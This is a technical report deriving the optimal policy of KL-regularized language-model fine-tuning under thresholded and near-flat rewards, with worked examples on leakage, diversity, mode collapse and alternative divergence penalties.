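# KL-regularized training with a thresholded reward: the optimum as a truncated copy of the reference model

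## Reference policy, reward and the KL penalty

KL-regularized training fine-tunes a language model with a reward. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each response a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. A penalty grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of a fixed earlier model. This penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers use this method to train chat models on human preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to train models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

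The penalized objective has an exact solution, so we can work out what a perfectly trained model would look like before asking what training produces in practice. If every acceptable response earns the same reward, then as the penalty weakens, the solution approaches the earlier model with its unacceptable responses removed.

### Policies, rewards and divergence

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. The probability of a complete response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for a given prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could write. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It is written π, and π(y) is the probability of response y. The notation omits the prompt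 because the argument applies to each prompt separately.

The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before a given round of reward training. Training usually starts from π_ref, so π and π_ref are identical at first.

The reward r(y) comes from one of two places. For a sum or a piece of code, a binary verifier compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Where no program can judge the response, developers train a reward model, a neural network that learns to score text from comparisons. People or automated judges look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a test suite for reward models, describe the usual formulation, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. The probability that y₁ beats y₂ is

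exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))),

and training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time. Only differences between scores matter here, since adding a constant to both leaves the prediction unchanged.

The KL divergence of π from π_ref is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

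where the sum runs over all responses and log is the natural logarithm. In words, it is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and suppose that only two responses occur, the wrong answer 398 and the right answer 408. The reference policy π_ref gives 398 a probability of 0.9 and 408 a probability of 0.1. If a trained policy π splits evenly between them, its divergence from the reference, KL(π‖π_ref), is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. With the arguments swapped, KL(π_ref‖π) is about 0.37, so the measure is not symmetric. If π always answers 408, its divergence from the reference is log 10, or about 2.30. Swapping the arguments then gives infinity, because π gives zero probability to 398, which π_ref produces with probability 0.9.

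### The objective and its optimum

Training seeks the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Here E_π[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from π, and the KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, so a small β ties the policy only weakly to the reference policy. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their RLHF runs, while *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as common. These values are hard to interpret without the scale of the reward, because doubling both β and every reward does not change the best policy.

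Setting β to zero, as some recent work on mathematical reasoning does, removes the KL penalty and leaves only the average reward as the objective. If a single response has the highest score, the optimal policy always gives that response. If several share the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal, including always giving the same one. This would be true even if the reward were perfectly accurate.

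For β above zero there is a unique best policy, provided the reward has an upper bound. The derivation starts from a guess at the answer. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This is the exponential tilt of the reference policy: each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the constant Z makes the results sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

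r(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)).

The objective J(π) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Put the expression for r(y) into it, and the two terms in log π_ref(y) cancel. What remains is

J(π) = β[log Z − KL(π‖π*)].

The term log Z does not depend on π, and the divergence KL(π‖π*) is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximizer, and the maximum of J is β log Z. Ziegler and co-authors stated this optimum in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved it in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) reached the same formula in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* by treating π_ref as a prior and the reward as evidence.

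In the multiplication example, suppose the verifier gives 408 a reward of 1 and 398 a reward of 0, and β = 0.5. The tilt multiplies the weight of 408 by e², raising it from 0.1 to about 0.74, and leaves the weight of 398 at 0.9. Dividing by Z then gives 408, the right answer, a probability of 0.45.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from π_ref | J at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 |
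| Exponential tilt | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.247 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.245 |
| Always 408 | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.151 |

At this β, a model that always answers correctly scores lower than the unchanged reference model, because the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward. At β = 0.05, the penalty is weak enough that the optimal model gives the wrong answer with a probability of only about two in a hundred million.

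### What training minimizes

The identity for J also holds for policies other than the optimum. A real model can represent only the distributions over responses that some setting of its parameters produces. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that within any restricted set of this kind, maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*). Training with a KL penalty is therefore an attempt to match the target distribution π*, even though the algorithm never computes π*.

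The penalty measures the trained policy's divergence from the reference policy, and training minimizes its divergence from π*. Both divergences have the trained policy as their first argument. For a policy and its target, KL(policy‖target) is usually called reverse KL, and KL(target‖policy) is called forward KL. Reverse KL penalizes a policy for putting probability where the target has little, while forward KL penalizes it for missing parts of the target. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning corresponds to minimizing forward KL from the distribution that supplied the training examples (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*).

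The difference matters greatly for diversity. Suppose the target gives probability 0.5 to each of two good answers, and the policy gives 0.99 to the first and 0.01 to the second. The reverse KL is about 0.64 and the forward KL about 1.61. If the policy drops the second answer entirely, the forward KL becomes infinite, but the reverse KL rises only to log 2, about 0.69, even though the policy no longer covers half of the target's probability.

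Textbooks accordingly call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering". GX-Chen and colleagues show that these labels describe what happens when the policy cannot fit the target. When they fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL put the curve on one peak, and minimizing forward KL stretched it across both. With a flexible distribution, either method recovered both peaks. The formula for π* thus gives the result of perfect optimization, and the direction of the divergence affects how an imperfect policy differs from that result. This is one way mode collapse can arise, in which a trained model concentrates its outputs on a few responses when many others are acceptable.

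### The log-ratio formula

Z is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it for a real model. For most purposes nobody needs to, because it cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

For any two responses, the log-ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is their log-ratio under the reference model plus their reward difference divided by β. It does not depend on any other response. Adding a constant to all rewards leaves the optimum unchanged, just as it leaves the preference probabilities unchanged in the Bradley–Terry formula.

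The reference log-ratio of 408 to 398 is log(1/9), or −2.20, and at β = 0.5 the reward term adds 2. The sum is −0.20, so the right answer, 408, remains slightly less probable than the wrong one. They would be equally probable if the reward difference were β log 9, about 1.10. More generally, a response rarer under the reference policy overtakes a more common one when its reward is higher by more than β times the log-ratio of the common response's reference probability to the rarer one's.

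GX-Chen and colleagues tested this prediction in a small simulation with two high-reward peaks. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference policy. The other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts a crossover at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. Consistent with this, the simulation showed a switch in which peak was more probable between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

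If two responses earn equal rewards, the reward term cancels out of their probability ratio for any value of β, so the optimal policy gives them the same relative probabilities as the reference policy.

### Why put a threshold on a score

A binary reward suits multiplication problems because each answer is either right or wrong. Requests for poems or advice have no clear line between right and wrong responses, but a learned reward model still ranks every response. Many responses may be good enough, and if their ranking mostly reflects quirks of the reward model, a small β magnifies those quirks, because the log-ratio formula divides every difference in score by β. A developer can avoid this with a thresholded reward, which counts every response scoring at or above a threshold τ as acceptable and gives all acceptable responses the same reward.

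There is some evidence that reward models rank good responses poorly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and the research group M-A-P, assembled 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Annotators had rated one text in each pair higher, even though the pairs were screened for errors and large differences in length. Four standard reward models, which output a score directly, picked the higher-rated text 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than chance. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging reached 81.8% on the English pairs, though two similar models reached only 57% and 63%. Because the annotators saw a difference between the texts, a threshold that treats both as acceptable discards a real distinction that a better scorer might have used.

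In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts. When they removed responses of unusually high or low quality, reward-model scores tracked the average human rating less closely. Part of that drop is statistically expected, because correlations shrink when the range of quality narrows, even if the scorer is no less accurate. Either way, the score gives less information for training about which response is better among responses of nearly equal quality.

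Prompts with several equally good answers offer a cleaner check. Malik and colleagues include prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. Their measure tests whether right answers score above wrong ones, and whether the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right answers. The 21 leading models they list scored between 67 and 91 out of 100. A model with a high mark can still have arbitrary preferences among right answers, since the spread can be smaller than the gap and still well above zero.

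### Entropy, effective number and pass@k

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y).

A policy that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero, and one that chooses evenly among N answers has an entropy of log N. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of answers. An effective number of 3 means that the distribution is as spread out as one with three equally likely answers.

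The count depends on what counts as the same answer. Two responses can express one idea in different words, so counting exact strings overstates variety. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time and had another model label what each response compared time to. Of the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. Eleven comparisons appeared, but the effective number was only 1.86. Two equally common metaphors would give nearly the same effective number, so it helps to report the share of the most common answer as well.

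For problems with a checkable answer, researchers more often report coverage, or pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Putting an observed success rate straight into this formula gives an estimate that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains. The standard remedy, which *Beyond pass@k* (2026) also uses, is to draw n samples, count the m correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of k from the n includes a correct one:

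1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer in ten samples and k = 5, this gives 0.50, against 0.41 from the direct formula.

For a single problem, pass@k depends only on p, so it doesn't measure diversity, although it is often read that way. A model that returns the same correct proof every time has a pass@k of 1 and an effective number of 1. Averaged over a set of problems, pass@k also depends on how success is distributed among them. With two problems, a model that always solves one and never the other averages 0.5 at every k, while a model that solves each half the time averages 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.999 at k = 10.

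## The optimum when all acceptable responses earn the same reward

A step reward gives all responses that score at or above the threshold τ the same reward, which is Δ higher than the reward for all responses below it. A binary verifier is the simplest case, with rewards of 1 and 0, so Δ = 1. Only reward differences affect the optimum, so the derivation can set the lower reward to zero.

### The exponential tilt of a step reward

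The acceptance rate A is the probability that the reference policy gives an acceptable response to the prompt. If A is 0 or 1, all the responses it can give earn the same reward and the optimum is the reference policy itself. The interesting cases lie in between. The exponential tilt multiplies the probability of each acceptable response by exp(Δ/β) and leaves the other probabilities as they were. The total is then

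Z = (1 − A) + A exp(Δ/β),

and dividing by it gives the optimum:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Δ/β) / Z if y is acceptable,

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) / Z if it is not.

Every acceptable response has the same multiplier, exp(Δ/β)/Z, so the ratios between their probabilities are the same as under the reference policy at every β. The unacceptable responses also share a multiplier, so the reference policy's most common mistake remains the most common under the optimal policy.

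GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 possible responses, where two groups of responses earned the same high reward but one was 15 times as probable as the other under the reference policy. The ratio was the same under the trained policy. Training started from a uniform distribution rather than the reference policy, so the ratio must have come from the penalty.

What β does change is the split between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Adding up the probabilities on each side gives the odds that the optimal policy's response is acceptable:

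odds = (A / (1 − A)) · exp(Δ/β).

In the multiplication example at β = 0.5, this turns reference odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 0.82 to 1, which correspond to the probability of 0.45 found earlier.

The leakage, the probability that the optimal policy still places on unacceptable responses, is

L = (1 − A) / ((1 − A) + A exp(Δ/β)).

Write π_trunc for the truncated reference distribution, which equals π_ref(y)/A on acceptable responses and zero elsewhere, and π_rej for the reference policy conditioned on the response being unacceptable. Then

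π\* = (1 − L) π_trunc + L π_rej.

The optimum is a mixture of two fixed distributions, and β sets only the proportions. As β falls towards zero, exp(Δ/β) grows without limit, L goes to zero, and the optimum approaches π_trunc. The multiplier on acceptable responses rises towards 1/A but never exceeds it. This report later uses that cap to connect the result to quantilization.

Drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping the first acceptable one gives a sample from π_trunc without any training. This takes 1/A draws on average.

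A capped reward, which is constant above the threshold but varies below it, leads to the same limit as long as the rewards of unacceptable responses stay at least a fixed amount below the cap. Acceptable responses again share one multiplier, so their probability ratios are exactly those of the reference policy. The ratios among unacceptable responses change, with near misses becoming more likely relative to worse failures. If every unacceptable response earns at least Δ less than the acceptable ones, the formula for L gives an upper bound on the leakage.

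### A five-response example

Dymetman illustrates the limit with a prompt with five possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three are acceptable. So A is 0.5, and the truncated reference distribution is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0).

With Δ = 1 and β = 0.2, the tilt multiplies the weight of each acceptable response by e⁵, about 148. Z is about 74.7. The optimum gives the three acceptable responses probabilities of 0.199, 0.437 and 0.358, and leakage is 0.7%. The table compares this with other values of β, and with a graded reward of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three acceptable responses and zero for the other two.

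| Distribution | First | Second | Third | Unacceptable (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 0.500 |
| Step reward, β = 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.269 |
| Step reward, β = 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.007 |
| Step reward, β = 0.02 | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.360 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| Graded reward, β = 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.440 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Graded reward, β = 0.02 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.00008 | below 10⁻²⁰ |

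At β = 0.2 the two rewards lead to fairly similar policies. At β = 0.02 the policies are very different, although both have eliminated the errors. Under the step reward, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.02 removes the remaining probability on errors and doesn't change the relative probabilities of the acceptable responses. Under the graded reward at β = 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by e⁵ compared with the reference policy. As a result, 98.5% of the probability goes to the first response, which was the rarest of the three under the reference policy. The smaller β is, the flatter the reward must be to avoid this.

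### How the optimum converges

Different measures of how close π\* is to π_trunc give different results. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, proved that the total variation distance between π\* and π_trunc goes to zero as β does. Their formula for this distance is the leakage L. In the five-response example at β = 0.2, the distance is therefore 0.007, so the probabilities that π\* and π_trunc give to any set of responses differ by at most 0.007.

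Dymetman proved that the forward KL from the limit also vanishes. On acceptable responses, π\* is π_trunc multiplied by 1 − L, so the log-ratio of the two is the same everywhere that π_trunc has any probability, and

KL(π_trunc‖π\*) = −log(1 − L).

For small L this is almost equal to L. With the arguments swapped, however, KL(π\*‖π_trunc) is infinite at every positive β, because the optimum gives each unacceptable response some probability and π_trunc gives it none. A single unacceptable response makes the divergence infinite, however small its probability under the optimum.

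A standard language model gives every token a positive probability at every step, so it also gives every unacceptable response a positive probability, and KL(π‖π_trunc) is infinite for all such models. Samples from π and π_trunc may still be impossible to tell apart in practice, but minimizing this KL cannot work as a training method, because it does not distinguish better models from worse ones. Some training methods instead minimize the forward KL, KL(π_trunc‖π), which is normally finite.

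### The closest fully acceptable distribution

The truncated reference distribution can also be described without mentioning rewards, as the distribution closest to the reference policy among all those that give only acceptable responses.

Let q be any distribution that gives only acceptable responses. Wherever q has probability, π_ref(y) = A π_trunc(y). Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

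KL(q‖π_ref) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / (A π_trunc(y))) = KL(q‖π_trunc) − log A.

The term −log A is the same for every q, and the other term is zero when q is π_trunc and positive otherwise. So π_trunc is the unique fully acceptable distribution closest to the reference policy, and its divergence from that policy is −log A. Information theorists call π_trunc the I-projection of the reference policy onto the set of fully acceptable distributions.

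For a policy q that gives only acceptable responses, the minimum KL divergence from the reference policy depends only on A, the probability that the reference policy gives an acceptable response. The minimum is 0.69 when A is one half and 6.91 when A is one in a thousand. If q changes the relative probabilities of the acceptable responses, the divergence increases by KL(q‖π_trunc). In the five-response example, always giving the first response produces a divergence of 2.30, which is the minimum of 0.69 plus 1.61 for dropping the other two acceptable responses.

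A similar result holds when some leakage remains. The divergence of any distribution from π_ref splits into three parts, which come from the change in the acceptance rate, the change in the mix of acceptable responses, and the change in the mix of unacceptable ones. The tilt makes the second and third parts zero. It is therefore the closest distribution to the reference policy among all those with the same acceptance rate μ, and its cost is

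μ log(μ/A) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − A)).

At β = 0.2 in the example this comes to 0.65, already most of the 0.69 that full acceptability costs.

### Why β = 0 is different

When β is exactly zero, any mixture of the highest-scoring responses is optimal, so the truncated reference distribution ties with every other fully acceptable distribution. For positive β, the value of a fully acceptable distribution q is

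J(q) = Δ + β log A − β KL(q‖π_trunc),

so among these distributions π_trunc always comes first. The limit of the optimum as β goes to zero is therefore a single distribution, even though the objective at zero has infinitely many optima.

The last term also gives the size of the preference, which is proportional to β. In the five-response example, always giving the first response lowers J by 1.61β compared with the more diverse π_trunc. At β = 0.001, this reduction is only 0.0016, while the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is 1.

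The margin matters once a policy also gives some unacceptable responses. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the same five responses. The first gives acceptable responses 93% of the time, in exactly the same proportions as π_trunc, and its total variation distance from π_trunc is 0.07. The second has probabilities of (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), so it is acceptable 98% of the time but nearly always gives the third response, and its distance from π_trunc is 0.54. Their divergences from the reference policy are about 0.44 and 1.22. The second policy's average reward is 0.05 higher and its penalty is 0.78β larger, so it has the higher J whenever β is below about 0.064. An algorithm that could reach the exact optimum would choose neither policy, but one restricted to imperfect policies might well choose the second. This is how a small model in another of Dymetman's experiments came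 to repeat a single sequence.

When β is zero, the objective doesn't choose between the tied policies, but the training algorithm may, because training usually starts from the reference policy and may not move further from it than necessary. This idea works exactly for an idealized form of natural policy gradient, which measures the size of each update by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than in its parameters. With infinitely small steps and a separate adjustable probability for each response, the policy after training for a time t is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(t·r(y)), which is the exponential tilt with β = 1/t. Training for longer without a penalty therefore passes through the same policies as weakening the penalty, and approaches π_trunc.

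*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses this correspondence to prove a more general result for problems with many steps. The limit there is the optimal policy closest to the initial one, as measured by a divergence suited to such problems. The paper also cites methods with finite step sizes that break the tie differently, converging to the optimal policy with the greatest entropy. In the five-response example, that policy would give each acceptable response a probability of one third.

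*RL's Razor* (2025) makes the stronger claim that, with a binary reward and under certain regularity conditions, policy gradient converges to the optimal policy closest in KL to the starting one, among those the model can represent. Its argument treats training as alternating between moving to the closest fully acceptable distribution and fitting the model to that distribution. Ordinary gradient ascent does not take the first step in full. For a softmax policy with one adjustable score per response, the log-ratio of the probabilities of two acceptable responses changes at the rate (π(y₁) − π(y₂))(1 − E_π[r]) when Δ = 1. If one is more probable than the other, the ratio between them therefore keeps growing as long as the policy makes any mistakes. This means that policy gradient's tendency to stay near the starting policy is not a reliable substitute for a positive β.

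### Easy and hard prompts

A developer usually sets one β for a whole training run, but A varies from prompt to prompt, and the leakage varies with it. The table uses Δ = 1.

| Acceptance rate of the reference policy | Acceptable output at β = 0.2 | β needed for 99% acceptable output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.218 |
| 0.1 | 94.3% | 0.147 |
| 0.01 | 60.0% | 0.109 |
| 0.001 | 12.9% | 0.087 |

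At β = 0.2, the optimal policy almost always answers acceptably on a prompt where the reference policy does so half the time, but it still fails 87% of the time on a prompt where the reference policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts. More training at the same β would not help, because this is the exact optimum. On the harder prompt, the divergence penalty for becoming reliable would exceed the reward gained.

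Solving the odds formula for β gives the last column. To reach an acceptance level μ above A, the developer needs

β = Δ / [log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A)].

The required β changes slowly with the acceptance rate A because A enters through a logarithm. Between the first and last rows, A falls by a factor of 500, but the β needed for 99% falls by a factor of only 2.5. A modest reduction in β can therefore change the responses to a prompt from mostly wrong to mostly right.

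Dymetman recommends thinking in terms of μ for this reason. A target of 90% acceptable output means the same thing for any model, but it corresponds to β = 0.23 when A is 0.1 and to β = 0.46 when A is 0.5. If A is already 0.9, no reward training is needed, and the formula gives an infinite β. The drawback is having to estimate A, for instance by running the verifier on a batch of samples from the reference policy. This is easy when acceptable responses are common, but the estimate matters least for those prompts. When A is one in a thousand, a batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing no acceptable response.

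At the smallest values of β in use, these differences between prompts disappear. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.001, exp(Δ/β) is about 10⁴³⁴, so leakage is negligible on any prompt for which the reference policy has a realistic chance of giving an acceptable answer. If a model trained with these settings still makes mistakes on such a prompt, they come from training that stopped short of the optimum or from a failure to generalize beyond the training prompts, not from the objective.

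### Penalties other than reverse KL

The standard penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is a reverse KL. Some researchers have proposed other penalties in the hope of more varied output. Most of the proposals belong to one family, the f-divergences:

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL. Choosing −log u gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), and (u − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

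If f is strictly convex, meaning that its graph contains no straight segments, the optimum keeps the reference ratios among equally rewarded responses, so π(y)/π_ref(y) depends on y only through its reward. Suppose a policy doubles the probability of one acceptable response and leaves another, equally probable under the reference policy, unchanged. Multiplying both by 1.5 instead would keep their combined probability, and therefore the average reward, the same. But it would lower the average of f over the two because f is strictly convex, so the original policy was not optimal. The same argument works for unequal reference probabilities, with a weighted average in place of 1.5.

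When f is also smooth, calculus gives the ratio itself. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a constant λ that makes the probabilities sum to one, leads to

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β),

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of the derivative of f. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) derived an equivalent solution for a choice among a fixed set of actions. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, brought it to the training of language models on preferences, and Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, proved that the constant λ is unique. Both papers require that f′ be undefined at zero, which guarantees that every response keeps some probability. The two KL divergences meet this condition. The chi-squared divergence does not, and where the formula would give a negative probability the optimum is zero.

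For the forward KL, GX-Chen and colleagues write the solution as

π\*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is the one number above the maximum reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. They note that Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, had arrived at a similar solution for a finite set of actions. In general Λ has no closed form, but with a step reward it is the larger root of a quadratic equation. In the five-response example at β = 0.2, Λ is about 1.11 and the optimum is (0.182, 0.400, 0.328, 0.045, 0.045). The ratios among the acceptable responses are the same as before, but the leakage is 9%, against 0.7% under the reverse KL.

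So the choice of penalty affects the leakage, and the effect can go either way. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.2, the exact optima give these shares of acceptable output:

| Penalty | Acceptance rate 0.5 | Acceptance rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 99.3% | 12.9% |
| Forward KL | 91.0% | 80.0% |
| Chi-squared | 100% | 0.35% |

A given β is not equally strict under different penalties, so the columns cannot be used to rank them, but they do show how differently the penalties behave on a hard prompt. The forward KL is large when a policy abandons responses that are common under the reference policy, but it increases little when a rare response becomes common. Its leakage is always below β/Δ, however small A is, but shrinks only in proportion to β, whereas leakage under the reverse KL eventually shrinks exponentially in 1/β. The chi-squared divergence grows with the square of the amplification,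 so it heavily penalizes making rare successes more common. On easier prompts, unlike either KL divergence, it can eliminate leakage entirely, because the optimum is exactly the truncated reference distribution once β is at or below AΔ/2. In the five-response example, this happens at β = 0.25.

All of this requires strict convexity. Total variation distance is an f-divergence with f(u) = |u − 1|/2, whose graph consists of two straight lines. Moving a given amount of probability from unacceptable to acceptable responses therefore adds the same amount to the divergence wherever the probability ends up. If β is less than Δ, an optimal policy moves all the probability off the unacceptable responses, and the objective has the same value however the acceptable responses share the moved probability. In the example, (0.60, 0.22, 0.18, 0, 0) achieves the same objective value as the truncated reference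 distribution.

The reverse KL is infinite for any policy that uses responses to which the reference policy gives zero probability. The forward KL ignores these responses, so if the reference policy never gives an acceptable response, a policy can move probability to acceptable ones without a direct penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the forward-KL optimum does so when β is small enough, and that any division of this probability among the acceptable responses is equally good. If the reference policy gives at least one acceptable response, the optimum under a step reward uses only responses that the reference policy can give.

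Wang and colleagues proposed alternatives to the KL divergence partly to preserve diversity. With a step reward and exact optimization, replacing KL with another strictly convex f-divergence does not make a rare acceptable response any more common relative to a frequent one. If the change makes a trained model's acceptable answers more varied, the cause must be rewards that differ among acceptable responses or training that does not reach the optimum.

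## When the reward is only nearly flat

A binary verifier gives all correct answers the same reward, but other rewards only come close to this. A learned score may level off without becoming constant, or a developer may add a small brevity bonus to a pass-or-fail test. Whether these differences in reward matter depends on β.

### How flat is flat enough

Suppose that the rewards of any two acceptable responses differ by at most δ. The reward term in the log-ratio formula then lies between −δ/β and δ/β, so

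exp(−δ/β) ≤ [π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] / [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] ≤ exp(δ/β).

The probability ratio between two acceptable responses differs from their ratio under the reference model by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). Two responses whose rewards are exactly δ apart reach this limit. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001, for which the factor is e¹⁰⁰, or more than 2.6 × 10⁴³. The same difference gives a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.05 and 1.1 at β = 1.

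To keep every ratio within a factor of 2 of its reference value, δ can be at most 0.69β, or about 0.0007 at β = 0.001. Learned scores rarely agree that closely. When a Bradley–Terry reward model predicts that one response will beat another 51% of the time, their scores differ by 0.04. That difference changes the ratio by a factor of 2.2 at β = 0.05, and by more than 10¹⁷ at β = 0.001.

If we split the acceptable responses into any two groups, the odds between the groups also change by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). The total variation distance between the optimum conditioned on acceptable responses and the truncated reference distribution is therefore at most tanh(δ/(4β)).

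| δ/β | Largest factor between two responses | Largest total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.69 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 1.00 |

These are worst cases. In a more typical case, suppose a prompt has very many acceptable responses whose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation d, independent of their reference probabilities. The tilt then divides the effective number of responses by exp(d²/(2β²)). This factor is 1.6 when d equals β and 90 when d is three times β. Noise in the scorer can therefore produce mode collapse even with perfect optimization.

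### Four reward shapes

Let s(y) be the score of a response and τ the threshold. We compare four ways of turning the score into a reward:

- a step with reward gap Δ;
- a cap, min(s(y), τ);
- a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(τ − s(y))), which rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at τ;
- a step plus a bonus for length or format.

Take four responses that are equally probable under the reference policy and score 4, 2.5, 1.9 and 0. With τ = 2, two are acceptable and the third is a near miss. Let β = 0.1 and Δ = 1, and let the response scoring 2.5 be the only one that earns a format bonus of 0.1. The exact optima are:

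| Reward | Score 4 | Score 2.5 | Score 1.9 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.000 | below 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻⁶ |
| Step | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Cap | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | below 10⁻⁸ |
| Sigmoid | 0.915 | 0.069 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |
| Step plus bonus | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

Above the threshold, the step and the cap are exactly flat, so they keep the even split. The sigmoid is bounded but not flat enough at this β. A response scoring x points above τ earns 1/(1 + eˣ) less than the maximum reward. This shortfall is at most β only when x is at least log(1/β − 1), which is 2.2 points at β = 0.1 and 6.9 points at β = 0.001.

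Although the bonus is small next to Δ, it shifts most of the probability to one of two equally acceptable responses. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a length reward capped at 0.3 to keep it from dominating the accuracy reward. Such a cap can prevent a long wrong answer from outscoring a short right one, but between two right answers, a difference of 0.3 at β = 0.05 still changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of about 400.

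The step gives a near miss, just below the threshold, the same reward as the worst response. Under the cap, a response that falls short by ε keeps a fraction exp(−ε/β) of the multiplier that acceptable responses get, so the boundary is blurred over a band a few β wide. Leakage can be considerable if the reference policy often produces near misses, and in the example it is 16%. The sigmoid is steepest near the threshold, but in the example it separates the two acceptable responses from each other more strongly than it separates the lower one from the near miss, because the scores of the acceptable pair are further apart.

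The reward shapes differ most when no sampled response reaches the threshold. Suppose Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples four responses to a hard prompt, and they score 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, all below the threshold. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A step reward is the same for all four responses, so all four results are zero. GRPO therefore learns nothing from the rewards, even though the exact optimum would still favour any acceptable response that the reference policy can give.

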